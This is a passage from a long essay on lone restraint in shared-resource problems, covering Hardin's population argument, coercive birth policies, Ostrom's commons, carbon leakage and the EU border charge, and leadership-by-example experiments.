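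### Fewer births without a law

Hardin wrote that freedom to breed would "bring ruin to all". Since then, fertility has fallen almost everywhere. The UN (2024) put the world average at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990, and expected the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that 136 countries and territories are now below the usual replacement level of 2.1, compared with four in 1950. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick calculate that the world figure for 2026 is at most 2.19, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They put true replacement at about 2.20, because in many countries more girls die young or fewer are born than in the countries where 2.1 is enough. They expect the population to peak at around nine billion in 2056 if current trends continue.

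A difference of 0.01 is well within the margin of error, as they acknowledge. It is much clearer that fertility is falling, and where it has fallen most. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), find the fall concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. In his lifeboat essay, Hardin expected these same people to keep multiplying. Fertility in Thailand fell from more than six births per woman in the early 1960s to fewer than two by the early 1990s, according to Prospect's *Too few people?*. Thai couples faced no legal limit on births.

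This is strong evidence against Hardin's forecast, but it hardly tests his claim about conscience. Most couples who have one or two children stop there because they want to finish their education, can't afford a bigger flat, or don't want a third child, not as a sacrifice for the common good. Hardin's argument is about people who would like more children but hold back for the sake of others, and nobody knows how many there are. The figures show that a population can stop growing without relying on such people. They also weaken the complaint about simpletons, because a couple who want only two children lose nothing when their neighbours have three.

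### The fear of being outnumbered

Hardin also asked what a welfare state should do about a family, religion, race or class that "adopts overbreeding as a policy to secure its own aggrandizement". Groups that limit their births then lose political influence. If two religious communities start out equal in size, but one averages two children and the other three, the first will have only 40% of the next generation. Where people vote along religious lines, it may lose every election. Lebanon distributes its parliamentary seats by religion and has held no official census since 1932, largely because its leaders fear what a count would show. In such places each community may see the other's births as a threat and its own restraint as surrender, much as rival powers view missiles.

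Perfect inheritance is a more realistic assumption here, because children take their parents' community far more reliably than their family size. But the argument now works only if the difference in birth rates lasts for generations. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by the age of 30 was falling in 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town or a village, and found that fertility had fallen in every group, including those where it started highest. Two communities can both have fewer children while the gap between them remains, but a group whose fertility falls below replacement will not grow forever.

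Their American figures show that a group can also have more children than others and still shrink as a share of the population. Religious women continued to have more children than non-religious women, and family size in both groups fell by about a fifth between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Yet the proportion of Americans who described themselves as religious dropped from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, and the larger families of religious women did not make up for the people who left religion.

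A community that has fewer children and is outnumbered as a result has no right to a fixed share of the next generation, and the larger community's children are entitled to their votes. But the smaller community has a fair complaint if losing its majority means losing its rights or its safety. Rawls's two societies avoid this problem because each governs itself. Within one country, a constitution that protects minorities would give both communities some assurance, and would be a better answer to the fear of being outnumbered than competing to have more children.

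### Mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon

Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He pointed out that we don't protect banks by appealing to robbers' sense of responsibility. Coercion can stop short of prohibition. A parking meter, for example, lets drivers stay as long as they like but makes it increasingly expensive.

Mutual coercion is a good answer to the unfairness of lone restraint. If every couple faces the same limit, nobody is a simpleton for observing it, and careless couples don't have more children than careful ones. It also resembles the collective scheme that Johnson thinks users of a commons have a duty to seek. But Hardin's version has three weaknesses when applied to childbearing.

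A majority who would have had only one or two children anyway can vote for a limit without giving anything up, while the whole burden falls on people who regard a large family as a religious duty. Parking meters don't divide the burden this way. Hardin's own selection argument also applies to a tax on third children. The tax would reduce births, but couples who wanted a large family enough to pay would still have more descendants than those who didn't. Only a limit that nearly everyone obeyed would stop the selection he feared. A national limit would also leave other countries free. Without a world government, a country that adopted one would be restraining itself while its rivals continued, so the fear of being outnumbered would return, this time between countries.

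In 1967 about thirty countries declared that families must decide their own size. Hardin rejected that right, and some governments soon acted as if they agreed. India suspended civil liberties during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, and in one year of it the authorities sterilised about eight million people, many of whom feared losing their jobs, rations or homes if they refused. Voters voted the government out in 1977. Indian women were then having about five children each. They now have 1.9, according to the UN Population Fund figures in Eastern Mirror's *India's population reaches 1.46 billion, sees decline in fertility rate* (2025). Most of that fall came after the mass sterilisations had ended.

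China limited most urban couples to one child from about 1980 until 2015. Officials forced some women to have abortions, and because many couples wanted a son, by the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls. The policy was cruel, and it is less certain how much it reduced births, because fertility had already halved in the 1970s under a campaign for later marriage and fewer births that also relied on official pressure. *Population: Delusion and Reality* (Amartya Sen, 1994) compares China with the Indian state of Kerala, where women were unusually well educated and no law limited births. Between 1979 and 1991, fertility fell from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala and from 2.8 to 2.0 in China. Kerala shows that a poor society could lower its fertility without compulsion, though one small state doesn't prove that compulsion achieved nothing in China. China's government now wants more babies.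 La Nouvelle Tribune reports that it pays parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three, and that it introduced a 13% tax on condoms in January 2026.

Hardin could correctly object that neither programme was mutually agreed, and Indian voters rejected theirs as soon as they had the chance. But that objection leaves him without an example of a free electorate that adopted a strict limit on births and kept to it.

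Any such law also has to specify whose births to limit. Hardin was a eugenicist, meaning that he wanted to improve the hereditary qualities of a population by influencing who has children. His 1968 essay argues that, in a just system, people who were "biologically more fit to be the custodians of property and power" would inherit more. CGO notes that the web page of his own archive records his public support for eugenics, including sterilisation, and for ending foreign aid and restricting immigration. Distillations' *A Tragedy with No End* (2024) adds that he favoured separating nations by ethnicity and religion, called a multiethnic society "insanity", and signed a newspaper statement that presented IQ tests as evidence of lower intelligence among Black Americans. In 2023 his former university, the University of California, Santa Barbara, condemned his nativist and eugenicist views as "morally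 repugnant". These views are a reason to be wary of leaving the word "mutual" undefined, but they don't affect the arithmetic of selection, which depends on the evidence on inheritance.

### Ostrom's commons

Hardin thought that a commons could be saved only by dividing it into private property or putting it under government control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, showed that users often save a commons themselves. One of her first cases was the West Basin, an underground reservoir near Los Angeles. In the first half of the twentieth century, water companies and industries were pumping out three times as much as the basin could sustain, and seawater was seeping in. In the 1940s the users formed an association, shared information and negotiated cuts, which a court settlement later made binding. They also pumped fresh water back in to keep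 seawater out. By the 1980s the basin was out of danger.

According to Distillations, Ostrom and her colleagues drew on more than 500 case studies, including Swiss mountain meadows, Japanese forests and Spanish irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries. The successful ones tended to have clear boundaries, users who monitored the resource and one another, small initial penalties that rose for repeat offenders, and a way to settle disputes. Maine's lobster fishery works partly like this. State laws from the 1870s protected egg-bearing females and small lobsters, but the harvesters divided up the territory themselves and have their own unofficial ways of punishing rule-breakers.

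State control sometimes fails. An international commission set quotas for Newfoundland cod in 1970 but overestimated how many fish there were. Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast in 1977, mainly to keep foreign fleets out, and then helped its own fishing industry expand. Between 1962 and 1992 the cod stock fell by 93%.

Ostrom's evidence refutes Hardin's claim that there were only two ways out, but it doesn't show that people restrain themselves when free to do as they like. The pumpers and lobstermen were bound by rules, with penalties for breaking them. The phrase "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" fits their arrangements better than it fits any birth policy yet tried. In the example of the five-boat lake, Ostrom's work supports calling a meeting of the owners more than it supports quietly cutting one's own catch.

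CGO argues that her research also counts against top-down population control. It does count against assuming that officials know best, but her principles are hard to apply to births. The people of a valley can keep out strangers' cattle more easily than they can decide who belongs to the next generation. Lobstermen can watch each other's traps without doing much harm, but when Chinese neighbourhood committees watched women for signs of pregnancy, the monitoring was itself a large part of what was wrong.

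### A small-family ethic

If compulsion is too harsh, a society might still encourage people to think small families are better. The philosopher Travis Rieder defends this in *Toward a Small Family Ethic* (2016). He argues that climate change gives people moral reasons to have fewer children, especially in rich countries, but he doesn't claim that everyone has a strict duty to stop at a particular number. A new person in a rich country will drive, fly and heat a home for eighty years, and may have children who do the same.

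Estimates of the effect vary widely. Paul Murtaugh and Michael Schlax (2009) attributed half of a child's emissions to each parent, a quarter of a grandchild's to each grandparent, and so on. By this method, an American woman who had one more child would be responsible for about 9,400 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide if emissions per person stayed constant, but under 600 if they fell rapidly. The larger figure is based on the assumption that her descendants will keep having children and burning fuel at today's rates for centuries, which recent birth rates make less likely.

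Even the smaller figure is far more than anyone saves by skipping a Sunday drive, but forgoing a child is also a far greater sacrifice. Many people want a second child more than almost anything else. Vance's principle, that we should stay out of a harmful group activity when we can do so without great sacrifice, would therefore excuse many of them. It would apply mainly to undecided couples, and an ethic based on reasons rather than duties suits them fairly well.

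Hardin would say that only conscientious people will heed a call for restraint, and that they will not pass their conscience on. The evidence on inheritance suggests this is a weak objection for the next few generations. A small-family ethic can spread through friends, schools and public example, and at the correlations the French survey found, selection would reduce its following very little. The objection would become serious if the ethic stopped attracting other people's children, or if genes for large families slowly prevailed, as Collins and Page expect.

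Sarah Conly thinks persuasion may not be enough. In *One Child: Do We Have a Right to More?* (2016), she argues that the right to have a family protects people's interest in being parents, which one child satisfies, and that it doesn't cover conduct that seriously endangers others. She concludes that a government may limit couples to one child if overpopulation threatens disaster. She rejects forced abortion and sterilisation and would rely on education, incentives and, if necessary, fines. But she has to explain how fines would be fair, since a penalty that ruins a poor family may be trivial to a rich one.

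Conly's argument depends on the size of the danger, and population forecasts have fallen since she made it. In 2015 the UN expected 11.2 billion people in 2100, but by 2024 it expected 10.2 billion, as Qazinform notes. Under a one-child rule that everybody obeyed, each generation would be half the size of the one before, so 1,000 people would have 125 great-grandchildren. She could reply that the rule need only be temporary, but China's experience suggests that births don't necessarily recover when a government lifts the limit. With world fertility already close to replacement, the case for a law is much weaker than the case for letting people decide for themselves.

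People who choose a smaller family have one advantage over the boat owner. Someone else may catch any fish she leaves in the lake, but a couple who stop at one child give their neighbours hardly any reason to have another.

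## When rivals take up what one party gives up

What a lone limit achieves depends on displacement, the share of the cut that others cancel. If the cut is R and displacement is L, the net reduction is

R × (1 − L).

On the lake, L is 0 if nobody reacts to the owner's cut and 1 if the other boats catch everything she left. If she goes bankrupt, her whole 20 tonnes disappear and her successor catches 25. L is then 25/20, or 1.25, and the net reduction is 20 × (1 − 1.25), which is minus 5 tonnes. (Measured against the 8 tonnes she meant to give up, L is a little over 1.6, because her successor catches 13 tonnes more than she planned to. The total is 105 either way.)

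L can also change over time. If the other boats already come home full, they can't take her 8 tonnes this summer, but their owners may buy bigger boats next year.

### Where the extra use comes from

In the simplest case, as on the lake, one party's restraint frees a resource that others want. The others take more only if scarcity was holding them back. Owners who stop at 20 tonnes because the remaining fish aren't worth the fuel will catch more when fish are plentiful, but those who stop because their crews can't process any more won't.

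A second route is through the price of oil. When one country burns less, the world price falls a little and buyers elsewhere burn more. But the lower price makes some wells unprofitable, so producers pump less. Suppose a 1% fall in the price raises other buyers' consumption by d% and lowers production by s%. For a country with a small share of the world market, L is roughly d/(d + s). If d is 0.5 and s is 1, others burn a third of what the country saves. If producers pump the same amount at any price, others burn all of it.

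Replacement is the same process on the seller's side. When a firm withdraws a product, the price rises, competitors expand, and some customers go without. With the same figures, competitors replace two-thirds of what the firm withdrew. The firm might be a steelmaker that loses orders because it pays for its carbon emissions, or an AI developer that holds back a model while a competitor sells a similar one. The replacement can also be worse than the original. If foreign steelworks replace 60% of the lost steel but emit twice as much per tonne, L for emissions is 1.2.

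An actor that has already cut back may also get a worse deal when it negotiates with the others. This last route is the least obvious because it does not depend on a market.

### Hoel's model: cutting before the talks

The Norwegian economist Michael Hoel analysed this problem in 1991. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) sets out the model. Two countries emit a pollutant that harms both, whichever one emits it. Each normally cuts emissions until one more tonne would cost it more than it gains, ignoring the other's gains. Further cuts become less valuable as the total cut grows, and more expensive as a country's own cut grows. One country then cuts further than its own interest requires, to set a good example.

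If the countries never negotiate, the second country cleans up less when the first does more, because the first has already done some of the most valuable cleaning up. Suppose each extra tonne cleaned up lowers the value of cleaning up the next by b and raises its cost by c. The second country then offsets a share L = b/(b + c) of the first's extra cleanup, which is less than 1 as long as costs rise at all. The first country's extra effort still reduces total pollution, but if b and c are equal, the reduction is only half the extra amount it cleans up.

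Negotiation can reverse the result. Each country judges a proposed deal against what it would get if the talks failed. A country that has promised to cut emissions anyway can no longer offer those cuts in exchange for cuts by the other, so the other can hold out for a deal in which it cuts less. Hoel showed that total emissions may then end up higher than if the first country had been selfish throughout.

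An invented example shows how. Two countries each gain 1 from every tonne of cuts, whichever country makes it. In the first country, the tenth tonne costs 1 and the twentieth costs 2. Costs rise more slowly in the second, reaching 1 only at the hundredth tonne. Without a deal, each country cuts until another tonne would cost it more than 1, so the first cuts 10 tonnes and the second cuts 100. If they negotiate, they are assumed to choose the cuts that maximise the product of their gains over having no deal, a standard assumption called the Nash bargaining solution. They can't pay each other in cash.

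| First country's policy | Total cut if talks fail | Total cut if talks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 10 + 100 = 110 | 32 + 146 = 178 |
| Cuts 30 tonnes whatever happens | 30 + 100 = 130 | 39 + 134 = 173 |

The good example shifts some of the cuts from the country where they are cheap to the country where they are expensive, and the total cut agreed shrinks by 5 tonnes.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the country with the cheap cuts set the example, the agreed total would grow. If the two countries could compensate each other in cash, they would agree on the most valuable total with or without the example, which would affect only who paid. Even with the numbers in the table, the example adds 20 tonnes when talks fail and loses 5 when they succeed, so it is worth setting if the chance of failure is more than about one in five. Hoel also assumes that the second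 country learns nothing from watching the first, but Brandt drops this assumption.

But later models give more reasons to worry about the talks. *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Konrad and Thum, 2014) finds that when countries are unsure of each other's costs, a lone commitment makes a deal less likely because it leaves less to gain from one. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) shows that a country expecting to negotiate later has a reason to stay dirty in the meantime, because the other side will offer better terms if it fears more pollution should the talks collapse. The paper also finds that delaying an agreement can even lead to more pollution than never negotiating.

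*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes a related difficulty called the hold-up problem. Countries that have invested little in clean energy can demand larger emission quotas because cuts would cost them more, and countries that foresee this invest less. Harstad quotes a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions complained that Denmark had a built-in advantage because it already relied more on renewable energy. Governments do make this argument, but the report doesn't show how much they gain from it. Harstad relies on theory because there are only two global climate agreements to study, Kyoto and Paris. Nobody has a good estimate of L for this route.

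### How much carbon leaks

The evidence on the market routes is much better. When a climate policy causes emissions to rise elsewhere, economists call the result carbon leakage. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes in which governments cap emissions and let firms trade permits. In the 25 modelling studies with comparable figures, leakage ranged from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. At the mean, a cut of 100 tonnes lowers world emissions by 73 tonnes. A negative figure means that emissions elsewhere fell too, for example because cleaner technology spread.

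Much of that range comes from differences between the models. Those that cover the whole economy give leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than the rest. Estimated leakage also falls by nearly 5 points for every additional 10% of world emissions under a cap. In one model, leakage through industrial competition drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort, because the most likely replacement suppliers then face a limit too.

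Studies of what happened after carbon-pricing schemes began are more mixed. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no significant effect. Firms in the EU scheme did not shift emissions to their own plants abroad, although firms in China's pilot schemes shifted some to sister companies outside the schemes. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies cut emissions even at plants that the schemes didn't cover. However, French and German firms, among others, put more of their investment into places without a carbon price.

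The trade result is less reassuring than it sounds because most of those studies cover years when European governments gave vulnerable industries free permits. They show that little leaked while the firms most likely to lose business paid almost nothing. Models of electricity in the United States suggest that leakage can be higher when a cap covers only a few states and power lines cross the border. One model puts leakage from California's scheme at 45%. Another, which looks at the switch from coal to gas, gives 42%, but that figure leaves out the extra gas production and the coal that America exported instead of burning. The study suggests that including both might raise total leakage above 100%.

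An OECD working paper from December 2025, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimates leakage for individual manufacturing industries in many countries. The median is about 3%, but a few industries with high leakage raise the mean to 14%. Rates are highest in basic metals and in small open economies. IISD's *The State of BCAs 2025* cites a similar OECD figure of 13% and International Monetary Fund estimates of up to 25%.

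These trade figures leave out the effect of cheaper fuel, so the full L is probably somewhat higher. Still, most estimates of L for a national carbon policy are well below 1. A country that cuts alone can expect to lose perhaps a tenth to a third of the benefit, and more if its main industry is steel or its neighbours sell it electricity.

### The EU's border charge

Europe has tried to reduce L by putting a carbon price on imports. Since 1 January 2026, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied in full to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, as Jones Day's *The CBAM Definitive Phase* (2026) explains. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, so a foreign steelmaker gains no advantage in Europe from paying nothing for its carbon at home.

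The border charge only partly prevents one kind of leakage. It doesn't stop other countries from burning the oil that Europe gives up. It doesn't help a European steelmaker compete in Brazil either, because exporters get no rebate of the carbon price they have paid, according to *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation*. The European Commission announced plans in July 2025 to deal with exports. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, a border charge lowers leakage by about 8 percentage points, which would reduce the mean from 27% to 19%.

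The OECD's *What to expect from the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* finds that the charge works by moving European purchases from dirtier to cleaner producing countries. World emissions may well fall if a clean steelworks in Turkey expands to serve Europe. But they change little if it sends Europe the steel it used to sell in Egypt, and a dirty plant supplies Egypt instead. The OECD also warns that the charge burdens European firms that use the protected materials. A machine builder in Italy pays more for steel while a competitor abroad does not, so machine production may move abroad instead of steel production. The Commission has proposed extending the charge to some finished products for this reason.

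So far, the evidence about the charge consists mostly of forecasts. Kulesza (2025), writing for the think tank ODI when importers still only had to report their emissions, found little direct effect on trade. Under rules adopted in 2025, certificates for this year's imports go on sale only in February 2027. According to *EU Expands CBAM*, the Commission says the policy has already encouraged more countries to price carbon. But the Commission was reviewing its own policy, and some of those countries may have had other reasons.

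### "If I don't, someone else will"

An individual can reason the same way about a job. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, considers a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons research. The scientist agrees that the research should not happen but says, correctly, that somebody else would do it otherwise. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover notes that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could use the excuse just as well, but that anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it very hard to answer.

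Replacement is complete only if an equally able person is ready at once and nothing else changes. L is 0.8 if the next scientist gets 80% as much done, and above 1 if the next one is keener, like the man waiting for George's job. A six-month vacancy in a ten-year programme might give an L of 0.95, but only if the lost time means fewer weapons. If the programme instead finishes six months late, the refusal has caused a delay, and its value depends on whether a treaty or a budget cut arrives in the meantime.

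Glover looks for the answer mainly in side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can choose more useful research, which the other applicants may not have intended to do. Refusing on principle also makes weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and lets the scientist campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. These effects remain even if someone else takes the job. But Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers may influence nobody, and then the consequences could favour taking the job.

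Another version of the excuse is that one person's part is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each bandit is responsible for his fraction of it. This is a strong reply to the view that imperceptible harms count for nothing, but it doesn't deal with replacement. If another hundred bandits are waiting to take any bean left in the bowls, the villagers go just as hungry when one bandit holds back.

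Some harms change in steps, so most single cuts have no effect. Suppose a fishmonger orders fish in crates of 50. A customer who gives up fish has about a one in 50 chance of causing him to order one crate fewer. Her expected effect is 50 × 1/50, or about one fish, the same as if he ordered fish singly. Replacement works the same way. If nine refusals in ten lead to an immediate and equal substitute and the tenth leaves the post empty for good, the expected L is 0.9, and each refusal has on average a tenth of its full effect.

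This reasoning assumes that the customer doesn't know how close the fishmonger is to cancelling a crate. A customer who can see that the fishmonger is nowhere near that point has no chance of causing a cancellation, just as a voter who already knows the result can't change it. Budolfson has argued that real supply chains contain so much waste and spare stock that one shopper's chance of making a difference is far smaller than we would estimate from the average. Where that is true, the expected effect is smaller too.

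### Which duties depend on L

A high L does not weaken arguments that don't depend on how much harm restraint prevents, such as Grisez's case against threatening cities, Kant's test and the appeal to integrity. But when L is above 1, other people suffer if someone acts on these arguments. That could change the conclusion for someone like Williams, who allowed that consequences can sometimes outweigh integrity, but not for an absolutist.

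Johnson's claim that a lone cut can't even help holds on a pasture where L is close to 1. For national carbon cuts, the estimates count against him. If four-fifths of a large national cut survives, the government can't call it pointless. A high L also makes the unfairness worse, because more of what the boat owner gives up goes to the people who refused to cut back.

The duty to take up the slack is the most vulnerable to rivals' reactions. Suppose again that two boats keep fishing and three owners will do whatever it takes to bring the total catch from 100 tonnes down to 60. If the two don't change their catch, the three must give up 40 tonnes between them. If the two take a quarter of whatever the three give up (L = 0.25), the three must give up 40/(1 − 0.25), or about 53 tonnes, which leaves them roughly 2 tonnes each. If L is a third, they must give up all 60 tonnes they catch. If L is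 higher than that, the stock collapses even if all three stay in harbour, and only a limit that also binds the other two can save it.

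## When rivals follow: experiments and cases

Displacement can also be negative. Suppose the boat owner gives up 8 tonnes and each of the other four, seeing this, gives up 2. Together they add 8 tonnes to her cut, so L is −1 and the net reduction is 8 × (1 + 1), or 16 tonnes. People who urge a country or a company to go first usually hope for something like this.

### How an example can change a rival's choice

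Restraint can lead rivals to follow by showing them that it is affordable. If the owner can live on 12 tonnes, perhaps by selling fresher fish at a higher price, the others learn that they could do the same. From 2000 Germany paid households and firms generously for solar power. Their orders helped manufacturers cut the price of panels, and countries that care little about the climate now buy them because they are cheap. Such an example works even on selfish rivals, but only if restraint does turn out to be cheap.

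A first mover can also reveal something only she knows. Suppose the owner has paid for a survey that suggests the fish are dying out. If she only tells the others, they may suspect she wants them to leave more for her. If she cuts her own catch, they have more reason to believe her, because the cut would be a waste of money if the stock were healthy. An AI developer that delays a product after worrying test results may send a similar signal.

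The third way is to reassure conditional cooperators, the people who will hold back if others do. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player gets 5 by continuing while the rival restrains, and 3 if both restrain. Suppose one player would be so troubled by taking advantage of the rival that the 5 is worth only 2 to him. He then prefers to restrain if the rival restrains, and to continue if the rival continues. For him, this is an assurance game, and seeing the rival restrain first gives him a reason to follow.

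Finally, restraint by a few owners may become a norm. Once most owners keep to 12 tonnes, one who takes 20 may lose friends or customers. A norm develops more slowly than the other effects, but it can outlast the person who started it.

Hourdequin relies mainly on the last two. In *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, her reply to Johnson, she argues that one-sided cuts can change the structure of a collective problem. Such problems are hard to solve among people who behave like the players in textbook game theory, but much easier among people who are inclined to cooperate and trust others to reciprocate. She concludes that we need norms that encourage restraint and ought to follow them ourselves. Johnson wants more than a disposition to cooperate. In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué*, he calls for collective schemes that also ensure that the environment benefits in proportion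 to people's sacrifices.

Part of this disagreement is factual. If most people are conditional cooperators, who match what they see others do, Hourdequin's policy could succeed without much of a scheme. If most are free riders, or match others only a little, the first mover will end up roughly where Johnson predicts.

### Who would follow

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports an experiment on how common conditional cooperators are. The experiment put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or pay into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor got back only 0.4. If all four students paid in everything, each would finish with 32 tokens instead of 20, but any one of them would do better still by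 keeping their own. The students played only once, so nobody could gain from a good reputation.

The students had to say in advance how much they would pay in for each whole-number average the others might pay, from 0 to 20 tokens. These answers determined the actual payment of one randomly chosen member of each group, so a generous answer could cost a student money. Thirteen of the 44 students (30%) answered zero throughout. Half paid in more as the others paid in more. Another six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then paid in less as the others' average rose further.

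Even the conditional cooperators mostly gave a little less than the others. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and just 12% of the group's answers were above the average they were responding to. Fischbacher and colleagues think this helps explain why cooperation usually declines when people play such games repeatedly. If everybody gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, an average of 10 tokens shrinks to about 3 after five rounds, even if nobody becomes more selfish.

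Forty-four students from one university are a small sample, but later work supports the general picture. In 2018 Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk pooled data on about 7,000 people who had played versions of this game and classified roughly 60% as conditional cooperators and 20% as free riders. So if the boat owner's four rivals are typical, two or three of them might respond to her example, and one probably won't.

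### What leaders give up and what they get back

These figures show how people would respond to an average. *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003) tested how they respond to one person who goes first. The experiment resembles the lake in that players harmed one another and were in groups of five. Twelve groups played ten rounds with a leader and ten without.

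In each round, every player divided 20 tokens between two projects. The clean one paid 0.4 per token. The polluting one paid 0.7, but each token in it cost each of the five players 0.1. Moving a token from the polluting project to the clean one therefore cost the player 0.2 and saved each of the other four 0.1. Each player earned 4 if everyone polluted as much as possible and 8 if nobody polluted.

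In one experiment, followers put 13% less into a polluting project when they had a leader who set a good example. The leaders worked for the experimenters, who had told them to set very good examples. The leaders put in only about 3 tokens, while their followers still put in more than 15 in the first ten rounds. The leaders benefited from their followers' restraint, but by less than they gave up to set the example.

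By rough arithmetic, the gains were uneven. A 13% reduction to 15.4 tokens suggests that followers would otherwise have put in about 17.7. If all five players had done that, each would have earned about 4.5 per round. With the leader's example, each follower earned about 6.2 and the leader about 2.5. The group earned more overall, but the leader lost nearly half her income and recovered only about a third of what she had given up.

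A leader can gain from restraint if followers respond strongly enough. *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000), an earlier report on the same game, calculates the break-even point. A leader who gives up one token loses 0.2. If each of the four followers gives up half a token in return, the leader gets back 4 × 0.5 × 0.1, which is also 0.2. So the leader recovers the loss only if followers match at least half of the leader's change. The break-even point in the Zurich game happens to be the same.

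Actual responses were much weaker. A later experiment by van der Heijden and Moxnes (2011), in *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment*, used 19 groups of five with randomly chosen leaders who could do as they liked. When a leader put one token less into the polluting project, each follower put in about 0.2 less. That is well short of half, so a selfish leader would not cut back. Together, however, the four followers cut another 0.8 tokens for every token the leader gave up, which makes L −0.8.

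In other experiments, followers came closer to matching the leader's contribution. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, pooled many studies and found that leaders increase contributions overall. Followers contribute about 79% as much as the leader, so they benefit more than she does. Whether she gains from leading depends on how much more they contribute because of her. The 79% figure doesn't measure this, because followers would have contributed something anyway.

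*Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Levati 2007, with Werner Güth and two other economists) also found that contributions rise when one member goes first, and rise further if that member can exclude others from the group. Groups with leaders did much better than groups without, but only a minority managed to install a leader when they could choose. This makes sense if the leader expects to earn less than everyone else. The effect of exclusion fits Ostrom's evidence that successful users of a commons could punish rule-breakers.

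### Which examples work

Followers in the 2011 experiment responded less to a leader's restraint when it cost the leader nothing. In half of the rounds, the leader could avoid polluting for free, and the followers knew it. Leaders then polluted less, putting 10.6 tokens into the polluting project in the first ten rounds instead of 14.8. But each follower's response to a one-token change by the leader fell from 0.2 tokens to 0.08. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so followers polluted about as much either way. A country that meets its climate target by buying cheap permits abroad may therefore influence other countries less than one that makes expensive cuts at home.

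A drastic example did not have much more effect than a moderate one. When leading was costly, the instructed leaders of 2003 put about 3 tokens into the polluting project, and the free leaders of 2011 put in nearly 15. In the first ten rounds, their followers put in 15.4 and 15.5 respectively. Van der Heijden and Moxnes infer that it is probably better for two nations to go halfway than for one to go all the way. That is plausible but rests on a comparison between two separate experiments, and the second had no leaderless rounds to show what its players would have done without an example.

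What followers already know may matter more than either. For *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) paired 192 students in Nottingham. In some sessions they told both partners what a contribution was worth, and in others they told only the first mover. Each player could keep 40 pence or choose an option that paid both players the same amount, which was 0, 30 or 60 pence with equal probability. At 30 pence, a contributor lost 10 pence and the partner gained 30.

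When only the first mover knew the amount, she contributed 75% of the time at 30 pence if her partner could see her choice, compared with 15% if the partner couldn't. Partners who saw a contribution copied it in 81% of cases, and total contributions were 50% higher than when choices were hidden. But when both players knew the amount, going first did not raise the total. At 30 pence, partners copied a contribution only a third of the time. They never contributed when the first mover had not, and most first movers had not, so only 9% of partners contributed, compared with 27% when they couldn't see the first mover's choice.

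This is good evidence for signalling, but followers had a selfish reason to copy the informed leader, which limits how far the result applies to restraint. The leader's choice suggested that contributing might pay 60 pence, so followers who copied it were better off on average. News that the fish are dying out helps the boat owner only if it gives her rivals a selfish reason to stop too. Otherwise, they may hurry to catch what is left.

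Repeated play also makes it hard for one person to establish a norm. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, found that followers base their expectations more on what other followers did before than on what the leader is doing now. Once cooperation has collapsed, a leader can hardly restore it. An owner who sets an example while the fishery is in good order may therefore achieve more than one who does the same after ten years of overfishing.

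The lake shows how strongly others have to respond. Let *a* be the number of tonnes each of the four other owners gives up for every tonne the first owner gives up. L is then −4a, and a cut of R lowers the total catch by

R × (1 + 4a).

| Response of each follower (a) | Total catch if she cuts 8 tonnes | Cut she needs to bring the total to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | impossible |
| 0.2 | 85.6 | impossible |
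| 0.5 | 76 | 13.3 |
| 0.79 | 66.7 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 60 | 8 |

At 0.2, the response in the 2011 experiment, the total would still be 64 tonnes if she stopped fishing altogether. If every tonne does harm, her example nearly doubles the good she does, but it won't save a lake that collapses above 60. The row for 0.79 is optimistic, because Eichenseer's figure compares what leaders and followers contribute, not how much followers change. Even at 0.79, she has to catch less than her fair share of 12 tonnes because the others don't cut enough, so a leader who wants to save the lake usually has to do more than her share as well as set an example.

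Real owners have advantages over the students in these experiments, who were mostly anonymous and could not talk to one another. Five neighbouring owners can talk, as Johnson stressed, and one owner's restraint may help to start the conversation. But an owner also has more to lose than the students did, since she risks her boat rather than the price of a lunch.

### Osgood's small steps

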